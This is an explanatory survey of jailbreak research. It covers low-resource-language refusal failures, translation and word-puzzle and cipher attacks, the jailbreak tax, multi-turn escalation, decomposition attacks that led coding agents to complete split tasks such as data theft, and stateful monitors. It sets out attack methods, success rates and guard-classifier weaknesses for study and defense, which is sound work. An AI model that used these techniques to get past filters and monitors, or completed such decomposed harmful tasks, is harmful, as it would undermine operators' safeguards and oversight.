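At each layer, a language model represents a prompt as a long list of numbers called activations. Aziz and colleagues averaged the activations for harmful prompts in ten high-resource languages, did the same for harmless prompts, and subtracted one average from the other. Scaled to length 1, the difference is a direction *v* that points from harmless towards harmful. A new prompt *x* with activations *h*(*x*) gets the harmfulness score

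*s*(*x*) = *h*(*x*) · *v*

which is large when the activations lie far along that direction. When the researchers removed the direction from the activations, refusals of harmful prompts in high-resource languages fell almost to zero on Qwen 2.5 7B and below 15% on the other two models. The models therefore use this direction, or something close to it, when they refuse.

The score still separated harmful from harmless prompts in the low-resource languages. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Harmful prompts scored lower overall than in English, though. For example, if harmful prompts averaged 8 in English and 4 in Swahili, and harmless prompts averaged 1 and −2, the score would distinguish the two kinds of prompt in both languages. But a model that refused only when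 the score exceeded 5 would not refuse the average harmful prompt in Swahili.

Adding more of the harmfulness direction to the activations restored many refusals, and lower-resource languages needed more of it. Aziz and colleagues built a defense on this result. It uses a small classifier on the activations to detect harmful prompts, then strengthens the direction for those prompts and removes it for the rest. With 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each language to set the threshold, the models refused 67% of harmful prompts and 13% of harmless ones. The gap between these rates rose from about 34 percentage points to 54.5.

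Some failures remain after the repair, and their causes differ by model. On Qwen, in about two thirds of the remaining failures, the classifier correctly flagged the prompt but the model answered it even with the direction added. On Gemma 2 9B, the classifier missed the prompt in almost all of them. The method also needs access to activations, which customers of a closed model don't have.

Ifebi and colleagues tested three small models in 18 languages and found more mixed results. Two of the models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, are also in the study by Aziz and colleagues. For languages such as Hindi, Turkish and Swahili, they too found that harm was detectable inside models that failed to refuse. But the signal broke down for the lowest-resource languages. In Yoruba and Zulu, a classifier trained on late-layer activations did little better than chance.

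The two papers therefore disagree about Yoruba on the same two models, possibly because they measured different things. Aziz and colleagues used one middle layer, chosen because removing the direction there had the largest effect on refusals, while Ifebi and colleagues describe a breakdown in late layers. The prompts also differ. Ifebi and colleagues paired each harmful request with a harmless one of the same length and structure, for example by changing a letter that incites violence into a letter that encourages peace. Aziz and colleagues had 572 harmful and 500 harmless test prompts, which cannot all be matched pairs, so differences in topic or style may have made the two groups easier to separate.

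*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) supports the view that recognizing harm and refusing are separate, based on one multilingual model. In the model's middle layers, the direction for harm was nearly the same in English and in several Indian languages, with a cosine of 0.90 (1 would mean identical directions). But the change in activations that accompanied a refusal was almost perpendicular to the harm direction, with a cosine of at most 0.10. When the harm signal was added in a middle layer, it faded before reaching the output, unlike in the models that Aziz and colleagues repaired. How recognizing harm is linked to refusing may therefore differ from model to model.

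Some models fail to understand requests in low-resource languages. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) tested models that answer with the help of a retrieved web page. Four models of 3 to 14 billion parameters identified the goal of 99% of English requests, but only 10% to 48% of requests in four lower-resource languages. Their rate of harmful answers fell from 64% in English to 53% in those languages, though they didn't refuse more often. On requests that the models understood, the rate was about the same across languages. Larger open models and closed models mostly refused in every language.

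*TukaBench* (2026), a jailbreak benchmark for African languages, reports that off-target answers became more common in those languages even when the prompts were harmless. A small model's low attack success rate can therefore result from misunderstanding the prompts, as GPT-4's did in Hmong, and may rise as the model gets better at the language.

The evidence is strongest for mid-resource languages, where both studies with shared models found a usable harm signal that did not lead to refusal. A few dozen examples per language may be enough to recalibrate the model and correct those failures. If the signal is missing, as it may be in Guarani, developers must first train the model to represent harm in that language. Neither study examined the internals of a large closed model.

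### Translating everything into English before filtering

An operator who cannot change the model might translate each prompt into English and run the existing filter on the translation. In the running example, "uphayinaphu" becomes "pineapple" and the filter blocks it. The model can still receive the original prompt, so users can keep writing in their own language and a translation error affects only the filter.

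Translating prompts back requires a translator that understands at least as many languages as the chatbot. The attack by Yong and colleagues relied on Google Translate, which then covered 77 low-resource languages, and an operator can use the same service to translate in the other direction. This handles attackers who depend on machine translation, but native speakers can write slang, unusual spellings or dialects that the chatbot may follow better than the translator.

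Translating every prompt is safer than translating only those whose main language isn't English. A filter based on the main language would miss some requests that mix languages. Ifebi and colleagues tested prompts in which only the words that made the request harmful were in another language. When those words were in Yoruba and the rest of the sentence was in English, Llama 3.1 8B failed to refuse 82% of the time.

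Translation quality matters more for a word filter than for a guard classifier, because a word filter depends on exact wording. Marx and Dunaiski translated English prompts into each language and back, then compared the results with the originals. The average BERTScore, which compares meaning and has a maximum of 1, was 0.94 for Afrikaans and 0.89 for Xhosa. The average BLEU score, which counts matching sequences of words, was 0.67 for Afrikaans and 0.48 for Xhosa. Translation mostly preserved the general meaning but often changed the exact wording. A filter needs only one of the two translations, so it would probably lose less than these scores suggest.

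The best evidence that an English classifier can work on translated text comes from studies that graded translated answers. Ifebi and colleagues translated answers into English before giving them to WildGuard, a guard classifier that is less reliable in languages other than English. Its labels matched human judgments on every answer in a random sample, but the paper does not give the sample's size. Marx and Dunaiski, who also judged translated answers, warn that translation may distort the meaning. Neither study tested translating and then classifying as a filter on incoming prompts.

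Translation costs the defender much more than the attacker. Yong and colleagues give a 2023 price of $0.02 per 1,000 characters. At that rate, an attacker pays one cent to translate a 500-character request, while a service that translates a million such prompts a day pays $10,000. Running an open translation model would cost less per prompt but add hardware to maintain. Either way, users wait for the translation before the chatbot starts to answer, and mistranslations will cause the service to block some harmless prompts.

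Sending the translation to the model as well would let its English refusal training apply, and GPT-4 refused 99% of the English requests in the 2023 tests. But translation errors would then affect its responses. For example, someone who asked in Zulu for help with a school play script might get help with a computer script instead.

Translation relies on a model's judgment rather than a character rule, as does the image recognition that could read ASCII drawings. The Spanish word "piña", for example, can mean a pineapple or a pine cone. A table of fixed replacements would have to use the same meaning in every sentence, while a translator estimates the likelier one from context. If the translator is itself a language model, a prompt may also contain instructions aimed at it, so an operator who adds one has a second model to defend.

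## Word puzzles and substitution rules stated in the prompt

An operator can set up a translator in advance for an existing language such as Zulu. A user can also invent a disguise inside the prompt by scrambling a word, describing it in a riddle or declaring that another word will stand for it. The prompt then contains everything needed to recover the hidden word, but a reader has to understand the prompt to do so.

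### Known codes and private rules

Base64 is a publicly documented code that turns "pineapple" into "cGluZWFwcGxl", and a short program can reverse it. An operator can run that program before the word filter, and some filters decode common codes this way. The decoder has to run before case folding, because Base64 distinguishes capitals from lowercase letters and the lowercased string "cgluzwfwcgxl" decodes to gibberish. A Caesar cipher, which moves every letter the same number of places along the alphabet, has only 25 possible shifts, so a program can try them all.

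The other disguises in this table have no fixed decoder.

| The user sends | What it takes to recover "pineapple" |
|---|---|
| cGluZWFwcGxl | Running the public decoder |
| Unscramble "plane pipe" to get a fruit | Rearranging the letters and knowing which result is a fruit |
| The most disputed topping on a Hawaiian pizza | Knowing about pizza |
| "Umbrella" means the topping on a Hawaiian pizza that isn't ham. How do I peel an umbrella? | Working out the definition, remembering it and applying it to the question |

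A normalizer lowercases these lines and otherwise leaves them unchanged. It applies only its own rules, so it cannot replace "umbrella" with the meaning that the user has assigned to it.

A programmer could write a solver for anagrams. A filter can sort the letters alphabetically, which turns both "pineapple" and "plane pipe" into "aeeilnppp", without trying all 9!/(3! × 2!) = 30,240 orders of those letters. This method causes false alarms, since a filter that banned "listen" this way would also block "silent". A user who learns of the solver can also switch to a riddle.

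Private ciphers are harder to normalize because a filter can't try all 26! (about 4 × 10²⁶) ways to rearrange the alphabet. It has to find the rule in the prompt instead. It could read a rule written as a neat table, but a user can also describe the rule in a sentence or teach it through examples.

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) proves a general limit on filters that check a model's answers. The proof assumes that the model can apply any reversible rule a user gives it and that the filter doesn't know the rule. Any harmless answer could then be a harmful one in disguise, because some reversible rule turns one into the other. A filter that has to catch disguised answers as well as plain ones must therefore block everything or allow everything. This is a worst case, and real models make mistakes with complicated rules. A filter on incoming prompts also has an advantage,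 because the rule is often in the prompt. The paper argues that this doesn't solve the problem, since a filter may have to carry out a set of instructions to find out what they do.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove a limit on prompt filters. Their proof hides a request in a time-lock puzzle, which its maker can create quickly but a solver can open only after a set amount of computation. In the best-known version, the solver has to compute

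*x*^(2^*t*) mod *N*, where *N* = *pq*

by squaring *x* again and again, *t* times in a row. Somebody who knows the primes *p* and *q* can take a shortcut, but cryptographers believe that nobody else can. A model that has time for *t* steps can read the request. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't even tell that the prompt contains one.

Ball and colleagues designed the model in their proof for this purpose and concede that its behavior may be contrived. The word puzzles researchers have tried on real chatbots are much easier, and a filter as capable as the chatbot could solve many of them. The theorem applies to filters that use much less computation than the model, such as a normalizer.

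### Hiding the word and diverting the answer

In *WordGame*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested a jailbreak that replaces the most conspicuous word of a harmful request with hints for guessing it. A harmless version would ask how to slice a certain fruit and give hints about its name. The prompt tells the model to explain its reasoning about each hint before answering the request. An extended version, WordGame+, also has the model answer unrelated general-knowledge questions first.

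The diversion targets refusal training, in which developers often show the model a harmful request with two replies, a refusal and a harmful answer, and train it to prefer the refusal. Zhang and colleagues reason that this teaches the model little about prompts that call for solving a puzzle first, because neither reply is a natural response to them.

They added the parts one at a time to measure how much each contributed. GPT-4 judged the answers, and the attack could try more than once per request. The table gives the share of requests for which the attack succeeded.

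| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 | GPT-4 | Claude 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Word hidden behind hints | 98% | 62% | 68% | 38% |
| Also explains the hints first | 100% | 74% | 80% | 46% |
| Also answers unrelated questions first | 96% | 86% | 78% | 76% |

Hiding the word accounts for nearly all of the effect on GPT-3.5 and most of it on GPT-4 and Llama 2. On Claude 3, the diversion doubled the success rate. Results were similar on the full set of 520 AdvBench requests. With up to five attempts per request, the basic version succeeded on 37% of requests to Claude 3 and WordGame+ on 83%.

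The unrelated questions slightly lowered the rate on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that the extra complexity made the answers worse. But their figures are consistent with a sample of 50 requests, so the drops would be two requests on GPT-3.5 and one on GPT-4, which could easily be chance.

The experiment also lacks a condition that diverts the answer without hiding the word. Zhang and colleagues added a diversion to two older attacks on Claude 3, which raised one from 6% to 68% and the other from 0% to 46%, but both attacks already disguised the request, so the effect of a diversion alone is unknown.

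The models may not have needed to solve the puzzles properly either. GPT-3.5 wrote the hints and sometimes got them wrong, yet every model still found the right word. The rest of the sentence probably narrowed the choice of word, as with ArtPrompt.

Zhang and colleagues examined earlier attacks that replace a harmful word with an innocent one and found that models often mixed up the two meanings. One answer gave a weapon a peel and a stem because the stand-in word was the name of a fruit. GPT-4 counted that answer as a successful jailbreak, so reported success rates for such attacks may be too high.

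### Three puzzle formats

*PUZZLED* (Ahn and Lee, 2026; first version August 2025) hides three to six words of each request, instead of one, in a word search, an anagram or a simplified crossword. The model has to solve the puzzle, rebuild the sentence and respond to it. Ahn and Lee tested GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B on the AdvBench requests, with one attempt each. GPT-4o, itself one of the targets, graded the answers for harm from 1 to 10, and a score of 7 or more counted as a success.

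Each format succeeded more than 75% of the time on average across the five models. The best format for each model succeeded 96.5% of the time on GPT-4.1, 94.4% on Gemini, 92.3% on Claude, 86.7% on GPT-4o and 74.2% on Llama. These five rates average 88.8%, though the paper also gives the average as 88.5% and 85.1% in other places. That average comes from choosing the best format for each model after testing, so the average for each single format is a fairer basis for comparison with other attacks.

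ArtPrompt averaged 14% in the same test, far below the 52% that Jiang and colleagues reported. It reached 32.5% on Llama 3.1 8B, the most vulnerable of the five models, but only 1.2% on GPT-4.1. Jiang and colleagues allowed more attempts, but the comparison still suggests that ASCII art is much less effective against newer models.

Ahn and Lee argue that the puzzles exploit a model's reasoning ability. They tested 100 requests with varying numbers of hidden words. Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more vulnerable as more words were hidden, while Llama became much less vulnerable, especially with crosswords. A small model can't answer a request that it fails to reconstruct. They also found that the largest model was the most vulnerable and the smallest the least. But they describe their model sizes as anecdotal, and by those estimates Gemini is much smaller than Claude yet was slightly more vulnerable.

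A plain word filter would find a banned word that runs from left to right in a word search if the grid has no spaces between letters, because the word is still an intact string. It would miss words that run vertically or diagonally, anagrams, and words with some letters replaced by symbols.

Well-known codes have done much worse than puzzles on newer models. *Structured Semantic Cloaking for Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a word-puzzle attack succeeded on 66% of requests to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a cipher attack on 3%. The paper suggests that models recognize the Caesar cipher easily because it is common in their pretraining data and probably also appears in their safety training. This conjecture would also explain why Base64 largely stopped working on GPT-4 within months. Puzzles are harder to train against because they can take a new form each time.

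### Why codes of middling difficulty work best

*Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning* (Huang, Li and Tang, 2024) presents an attack that uses codes of adjustable difficulty. Each code is a bijection, a one-to-one mapping, so it gives every letter its own replacement and loses no information. The attacker generates a random code, teaches it to the model through worked examples in the prompt, and sends the harmful request in that code. The model answers in the code too, and the attacker decodes the answer. Changing more letters or using longer replacements makes the code harder.

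GPT-4o-mini labelled the answers, and people then removed the false positives, keeping only answers that were practical, relevant, seriously harmful, correct and specific. This is stricter than the judging in *WordGame* or *PUZZLED*. On the 320 requests of HarmBench, another standard collection, the attack succeeded on 86% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given 20 attempts per request, and 59% with GPT-4o, given 40. Eleven public encodings, including Base64 and Morse code, succeeded on 21% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 28% with GPT-4o, counting a request as a success if any one of them worked.

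Repeated tries more than doubled the success rate on every model, so the extra attempts explain some of the gap, but not all of it. Of 50 AdvBench requests to Claude 3 Opus, six attempts with random codes succeeded on 94%, while all eleven public encodings combined succeeded on none.

On most models, success first rose and then fell as the code became harder. Huang and colleagues sorted the failures on Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini to find out why. With easy codes, the models understood the request and refused it. With hard codes, they stopped refusing but produced jumbled text, or short replies that repeated the question and offered help. The chance of success is the product of two quantities that move in opposite directions:

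P(success) = P(no refusal) × P(useful answer, given no refusal)

Suppose that an easy code avoids refusal 10% of the time and that 90% of the resulting answers are useful, so the attack succeeds 9% of the time. A middling code that avoids refusal 70% of the time, with 60% of the answers useful, succeeds 42% of the time. A hard code that is never refused, but with only 5% of the answers useful, succeeds 5% of the time. These numbers are invented, but the measured success rates also peaked at intermediate difficulty. Within each family, models that could handle harder codes had higher peaks. Gemini models were the exception, with success still rising as the codes became easier, perhaps because they seldom refused even the easy ones.

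Huang and colleagues tested how codes affect models' general ability by giving them MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, in code. Scores fell steadily as the codes got harder. The researchers propose that translating the code, composing an answer and checking the request for harm compete for limited computation, so a harder code leaves less for the check. They contrast this with the idea of Wei and colleagues that safety training never covered such inputs. The results fit both explanations, because a harder code takes more computation and is also less like anything in the model's safety training.

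In the same study, Huang and colleagues tested guard classifiers by having one model check both the prompts sent to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its answers. They gave the guard the whole conversation, including the lesson that taught the code. Without a guard, the attack succeeded 74% of the time.

| Guard model | Effect on the attack | Harmless coded requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 9 points lower | 12% |
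| Claude 3 Haiku | Almost no successes | 96% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10 points lower | 0% |

Claude 3 Haiku stopped the attack by blocking nearly everything written in a cipher, which may be acceptable to an operator whose customers have no reason to use private ciphers. In the last row, Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded itself, at three times the cost of running it alone, and still missed most of the attacks. This is a problem for the principle that a safeguard should be as capable as the model it protects, because equal ability may be necessary but wasn't enough in this test.

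Teaching a code also makes the prompt very long, roughly 25,000 to 50,000 tokens in these experiments. An operator could treat an opening message of that length as a warning sign, although people paste in long documents for ordinary reasons.

### The jailbreak tax

If disguising a request in a difficult code makes the model's answer worse, the disguise might also limit the harm the answer can do. Researchers call this loss in answer quality the jailbreak tax. It is hard to measure with harmful requests because few people can judge whether dangerous instructions would work.

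Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided the problem by making models refuse harmless questions that have known answers. For example, they told a model never to discuss mathematics, or fine-tuned it to refuse such questions, and then used jailbreaks to get the answers anyway. They define the tax as

tax = (accuracy before − accuracy under the jailbreak) / accuracy before

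where "before" means before the model learned to refuse, and the second accuracy counts only the questions that the model answered. A model that falls from 90% to 45% has paid a tax of 50%.

A further test used arithmetic problems reworded so that Claude 3.5 Haiku's own safety training made it refuse them. A problem about apples might become one about bombs. The control used versions about unicorns and other harmless oddities, because an odd story might confuse a model even without a jailbreak.

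The tax, meaning the share of its accuracy a model loses under a jailbreak, varied widely between the eight jailbreaks. One that uses a second model to rewrite the request repeatedly reduced Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on school mathematics by up to 91%, and the largest drop in the study was 92%. Filling the prompt with examples of forbidden questions and answers barely reduced accuracy. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, the tax reached 26%. Attacks that got past refusals equally often could have very different taxes. For most attacks, the tax was about the same on Llama 3.1 405B as on the 8B and 70B versions.

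None of the study's eight jailbreaks was a cipher or a word puzzle. The closest was translation into Chinese, Serbian or Swahili, which reduced Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on the hardest mathematics problems by more than 40%. The study shows that a jailbreak can degrade the answers it elicits, but it provides little evidence about the disguises in this section.

### The tax on newer models

In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Anthropic, May 2026), Zhu, Wang and colleagues tested those disguises. Of the paper's 28 jailbreaks, 19 use ciphers, and many came from people whom Anthropic pays or invites to attack its safeguards. The researchers applied each jailbreak to harmless biology questions from five multiple-choice benchmarks and gave the resulting prompts to five Claude models. They tried ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best result for each jailbreak, as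 a determined attacker would.

The average tax fell from 33.1% on Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, to 7.7% on Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting. Part of the fall occurs because a stronger model starts from a higher score, so the same loss in points is a smaller percentage. But the loss in points also shrank, from 20.4 to 7.1. On every benchmark, Opus 4.6 under a jailbreak still did better than Sonnet 4.5 without one, which matters more to an attacker than the percentage lost.

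Role-play and similar jailbreaks barely reduced model performance from Sonnet 4 upwards, while the loss from complex ciphers shrank more gradually. Zhu and colleagues read transcripts from three of the models on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and found that accuracy correlated strongly with decoding success (*r* = 0.79). Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not.

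The two studies may disagree about larger models because some of the attacks that Nikolić and colleagues used had another model rewrite the question. A stronger target can learn to read a cipher, but it can't recover a detail lost in the rewriting. The studies also used different model families and tasks, and nobody has run both sets of attacks on the same models.

Some of the loss remains even on strong models. The loss averaged 12.0% on the benchmark that depended most on recall and 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, which requires the most reasoning. In a preliminary test of a few jailbreaks on a longer task, Opus 4.6 lost 40%. Zhu and colleagues also cite a 2025 finding by Guo, Sleight and Roger that models reason poorly when they reason in a cipher, even one they can translate accurately.

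There is therefore some evidence that disguising a request degrades the model's answer on demanding tasks, but this protection weakens as models improve. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on it in a safety case, the argument a company makes that its model is safe enough to release. The protection depends on the model failing to decode ciphers, and the company may well fix that failure by accident when it trains its next model.

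Disguises that beat the best filters still make the model much less accurate. Zhu and colleagues ran 25 harmful biology requests through the jailbreaks and checked the exchanges with Anthropic's deployed guard classifier. Most of the jailbreaks hardly ever got past it. An elaborate cipher that hides text in number sequences evaded it between 52% and 92% of the time, depending on the model, but reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. Only one method evaded the classifier at least 92% of the time while reducing accuracy by less than 5%. It leaves the question in plain English and puts text found by automated search in front of it.

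The study covers a single model family, and Anthropic was testing its own products. It uses harmless biology questions in place of harmful ones, and Zhu and colleagues assume the loss carries over. The multiple-choice format may also overstate a jailbroken model's ability. With four options, a model that decoded nothing would still get a quarter of the answers right by guessing, and choosing a letter is much easier than writing pages of correct instructions in a private code.

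## Requests split across several turns

A user can spread a request over several messages, so that a filter that checks one message at a time never processes the whole request. Researchers use the term "multi-turn attack" for several techniques that work differently and need different defenses.

Payload splitting cuts a banned string into pieces and relies on the model to rejoin them. Escalation begins with harmless questions and moves toward the harmful one in small steps. Decomposition splits a harmful goal into tasks that each look harmless. The user combines the results and never asks the model for the harmful output itself.

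Suppose an operator doesn't want its chatbot to discuss pineapples, including pineapple dishes. Its filter now joins each user's messages, with no space between them, before searching for "pineapple".

| Technique | The user's messages | Joined text | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payload splitting | Pine / Apple | pineapple | blocks |
| Escalation | What fruit grows in Hawaii? / Which one goes on pizza? / How do I peel it? | no banned word | passes |
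| Decomposition | How do I bake a sponge? / How do I make caramel? / How do I turn a cake upside down? | no banned word | passes |

In the last row, the user is making a pineapple upside-down cake and adds the fruit at home.

Joining solves only the simplest form of payload splitting, and it can also block harmless requests. If a user types "which is softer, oak or pine" and then "apple wood too?", the joined text contains "pineapple" and the filter blocks a question about timber. Joining also fails when the pieces aren't adjacent. A user can write "remember the word pine" and later "add apple to the end of it", and the filter then has to follow the instruction to recover the word, as it did with private codes.

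In the escalation example, the model's first answer would probably mention pineapples, so a filter that also checked the model's replies could catch it. In the decomposition example, the banned word doesn't have to appear in either the user's messages or the model's replies.

### What a monitor has to see

Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of the field, classified 45 multi-turn jailbreak methods by how the attacker organizes the harmful intent. In their formal model, an attack has up to *N* turns, and a judge gives the result after turn *t* a score *s*ₜ. The attack succeeds if

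*s*ₜ ≥ τ for some *t* ≤ *N*

where τ is the judge's threshold. Extra turns can therefore raise the success rate just as repeated attempts do, even if the conversation itself contributes nothing.

The review identifies four dimensions, and a method can belong to more than one.

| Dimension | What the attacker organizes | What a monitor has to see |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue escalation | The content of successive messages | The whole conversation |
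| Strategy refinement | A plan, which may change after each reply | The whole conversation |
| Trajectory branching | Parallel versions of a conversation that share what worked | All the related versions |
| Session splitting | Parts of the goal, each in a separate conversation | All the conversations, linked |

Decomposition counts as dialogue escalation when the steps share a conversation and as session splitting when they don't. Payload splitting has no category of its own, because the dimensions describe how an attacker pursues a goal, not how the attacker spells a word. Li and colleagues tested only methods from the first two dimensions because they found no implementations of the others that allowed controlled experiments.

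### Crescendo and gradual escalation

Crescendo, which Russinovich, Salem and Eldan introduced in 2024, is the best-known escalation attack. It steers a harmless conversation toward a harmful answer, using a second language model to write each message based on the target's previous replies. By the time the request becomes specific, those replies may already affirm the premises behind it.

In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared Crescendo with four other multi-turn attacks on 159 HarmBench requests. They first scored each attack with the kind of judge its developers had used, then counted only the successes on which three judges agreed. The table shows three of the attacks, each with up to 50 exchanges per request.

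| Attack | GPT-4o, own judge | GPT-4o, three judges | GPT-5, own judge | GPT-5, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 74% | 65% | 24% | 19% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 87% | 18% | 71% | 12% |
| X-Teaming | 88% | 73% | 57% | 38% |

Foot-in-the-Door also escalates gradually. By its own judge, it looks about three times as effective as Crescendo on GPT-5, but it does worse than Crescendo when all three judges have to agree.

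The number of exchanges also matters. With a limit of ten exchanges and no restarts, X-Teaming's success rate, as scored by its own judge, fell by 16 points on GPT-4o and 25 on GPT-5. Crescendo's rates hardly changed, which suggests that it depends less on long searches.

Newer models vary widely in how well they resist multi-turn attacks. In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) ran X-Teaming for five turns on the same 159 requests. It succeeded on 14% of them with GPT-5.6 Luna, 24% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 47% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 81% with the older Llama 3.3 70B. Multi-turn conversations also succeeded far more often than single translated prompts in the tests on African languages.

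### How much of the conversation an attack needs

Escalation might work because the content of the earlier messages makes the model more likely to comply with the final one, because a long conversation weakens the model's refusals, or because the attacker gets more tries. Li and colleagues tried to separate these explanations with two experiments.

One experiment compared three ways of sending the same requests to four models: directly, with repeated rewordings after each refusal, and through Foot-in-the-Door. The average success rates were 24%, 27% and 73%. Since the rewordings took a comparable number of turns, extra tries alone do not explain the gain. The size of the gain is less certain. Li and colleagues report a 71% success rate for Foot-in-the-Door on GPT-4o, but its rate on the same model fell from 87% to 18% when Zhang, Wei and colleagues required three judges to agree.

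The other experiment kept the number of turns fixed and varied the questions that came before the final request, across seven open models. The attack succeeded 89% of the time on average when the questions grew steadily more harmful, compared with 77% when mild questions were repeated and 60% when the order was random. Li and colleagues say the increasing order did best on every model, but it tied with mild repetition on two models and with random order on a third. The difference was large on Llama 3, where the increasing order succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 46% and 48% for the alternatives.

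Wei, Lee and Erichson approached the question from the other end. They took attacks that had already succeeded, removed the earliest messages and ran the rest in a new conversation. The target wrote new answers, but the attacker's remaining messages stayed exactly the same. If *v* is the attack's original score after *j* messages, and *v*ₖ is the score when only the last *k* messages remain, the effective horizon is

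*H* = min { *k* : *v*ₖ ≥ *v* − ε }

where ε is the largest drop in score that still counts as a recovery. For example, if the last two messages of a five-message attack do as well as all five, the horizon is 2 and the attack needed 2/5 of its messages.

One study tested X-Teaming and a trained attacker called TROJail on 200 requests, with at most five turns. On average, attacks of three or more turns needed between 50% and 60% of their messages. A larger run with X-Teaming produced 111 successful five-turn attacks, which needed an average of 51% of their messages, or between two and three each.

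In a two-turn attack, either the final message is enough on its own or both messages are needed. Two-turn attacks needed an average of 73% of their messages in X-Teaming and 68% in TROJail, so the final message alone was enough in 54% and 64% of cases. In those cases, the attack was effectively a single-prompt jailbreak that the attacker found through a conversation. Splitting the request did not hide it from a filter that checked each message, because the final message contained everything the attack needed.

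A longer history could even make an attack less effective. When X-Teaming failed, the researchers returned to its most promising point and continued for five more turns. The success rate rose by 10.5 points on average if the attack kept the full history up to that point, and by 17.4 points if it kept only the messages inside the effective horizon. This is evidence against the idea that models refuse less simply because a conversation is long.

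The result has limits, some of which the researchers point out. Replaying an attack is easier than discovering it, and the removed messages may have taught the attacker what to ask next. The horizon also depends on the judge and on ε. Because the target generates a new response each time, one lucky replay can make a horizon look shorter than it is. The researchers suggest repeating the replays. Attacks that no replay could reproduce have no horizon, so the averages exclude them.

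The two studies are compatible if the conversation mainly helps the attacker write a better final message, which may still need one or two earlier messages. The claim that escalation attacks work because they split the request is therefore too strong for the methods tested. The replay experiment did not include Crescendo, whose messages depend closely on the target's replies, so Crescendo's final message may need more of the earlier conversation.

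### DecompBench

The effective-horizon result does not apply to decomposition, where each step produces a necessary part of the outcome. Attackers have already used decomposition outside the laboratory. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The attackers aimed at about thirty targets and used a program to divide the work into small tasks for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The tasks looked like ordinary defensive security work, and Anthropic identified the campaign by combining evidence from separate sessions.

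*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) introduces DecompBench, which measures how agents (models that can use tools such as databases and file storage) respond to this kind of attack. Its 253 harmful tasks fall into eight categories, including data theft, financial crime and tampering with audit records. The researchers started from 101 handwritten templates, each a chain of dependent steps, so that the tasks would divide naturally. GPT-4o then split each task into three to nine subtasks, six on average.

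Three guard classifiers each received the subtasks one at a time, without context. Llama Guard 4 labelled 97.3% of them harmless, Granite Guardian 4.1 97.0% and Qwen3Guard 96.5%. On a sample of 150 subtasks, human judgments agreed with the guards between 95% and 99% of the time, so the guards' labels were mostly correct for the individual subtasks.

Operators care about whole tasks, though, and a guard can flag a six-step task at any of its six steps. If it flags 3% of steps independently, it flags at least one step in 1 − 0.97⁶ ≈ 17% of these tasks. The figure would be lower if the flags clustered in a few tasks.

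For whole tasks, the available comparison is between the agents' own refusal rates. Kothamasu and colleagues tested seven agents, once with the full task in a single prompt and once with the subtasks in separate conversations. In the split version, the agent remembered nothing between steps, but its changes to files and databases persisted. The first row of the table covers GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Opus 5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GLM-5.3.

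| Agents | Refused, whole task | Refused, split task | Completed, whole task | Completed, split task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six agents (range) | 88–96% | 6–17% | at most 3% | 43–68% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 24% | 2% | 16% | 32% |

A split task counts as refused if the agent declines any of its steps. At least two thirds of failed attacks on split tasks failed because the agent made an error, not because it refused. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer split tasks than their smaller counterparts, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. After reading the transcripts, Kothamasu and colleagues attribute this to overthinking.

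Splitting also makes a task easier, because the agent no longer has to plan it. Qwen3-Coder refused relatively few whole tasks, so its results show the size of this effect. Of the tasks it did not refuse, it completed 21% when they were whole and 33% when they were split. The rise in completed tasks therefore overstates how much splitting helps the attack avoid refusals, and the fall in refusals is a better measure.

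An attacker might instead give the whole task to a model with no safety training, which wouldn't refuse it. The researchers tested this with a version of Llama 3.1 8B modified to remove its refusals. It refused nothing but completed none of the 253 tasks, so a weak model without safeguards could not replace a strong one in these tests.

Some DecompBench tasks combine decomposition with something that resembles payload splitting. The program that splits the tasks sometimes stores a harmful detail in a file during one step and refers to the file in a later step, so the instructions look harmless partly because the detail is in the file. A monitor that also read the files might do better than the three guards did on the instructions alone.

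### Monitors that read the whole conversation

A stateful monitor uses information from earlier messages to judge the current one. The simplest version gives a language model the whole conversation so far. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested such monitors on 582 conversations in which a user split a harmful goal into steps and 583 harmless ones with the same structure. The harmful goals had three to thirteen steps, with a median of seven.

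They also asked when each monitor raised its first alarm. A flag on the opening message interrupts a user who has done nothing wrong yet, and a flag after the agent has sent out stolen data comes too late. They therefore defined a harm window, which opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the final goal. The table gives results for monitors built on Gemma 4 26B that raised false alarms on at most 10% of harmless conversations.

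| What the monitor reads and judges | Harmful conversations flagged | First flag inside the harm window |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message | 78% | 33% |
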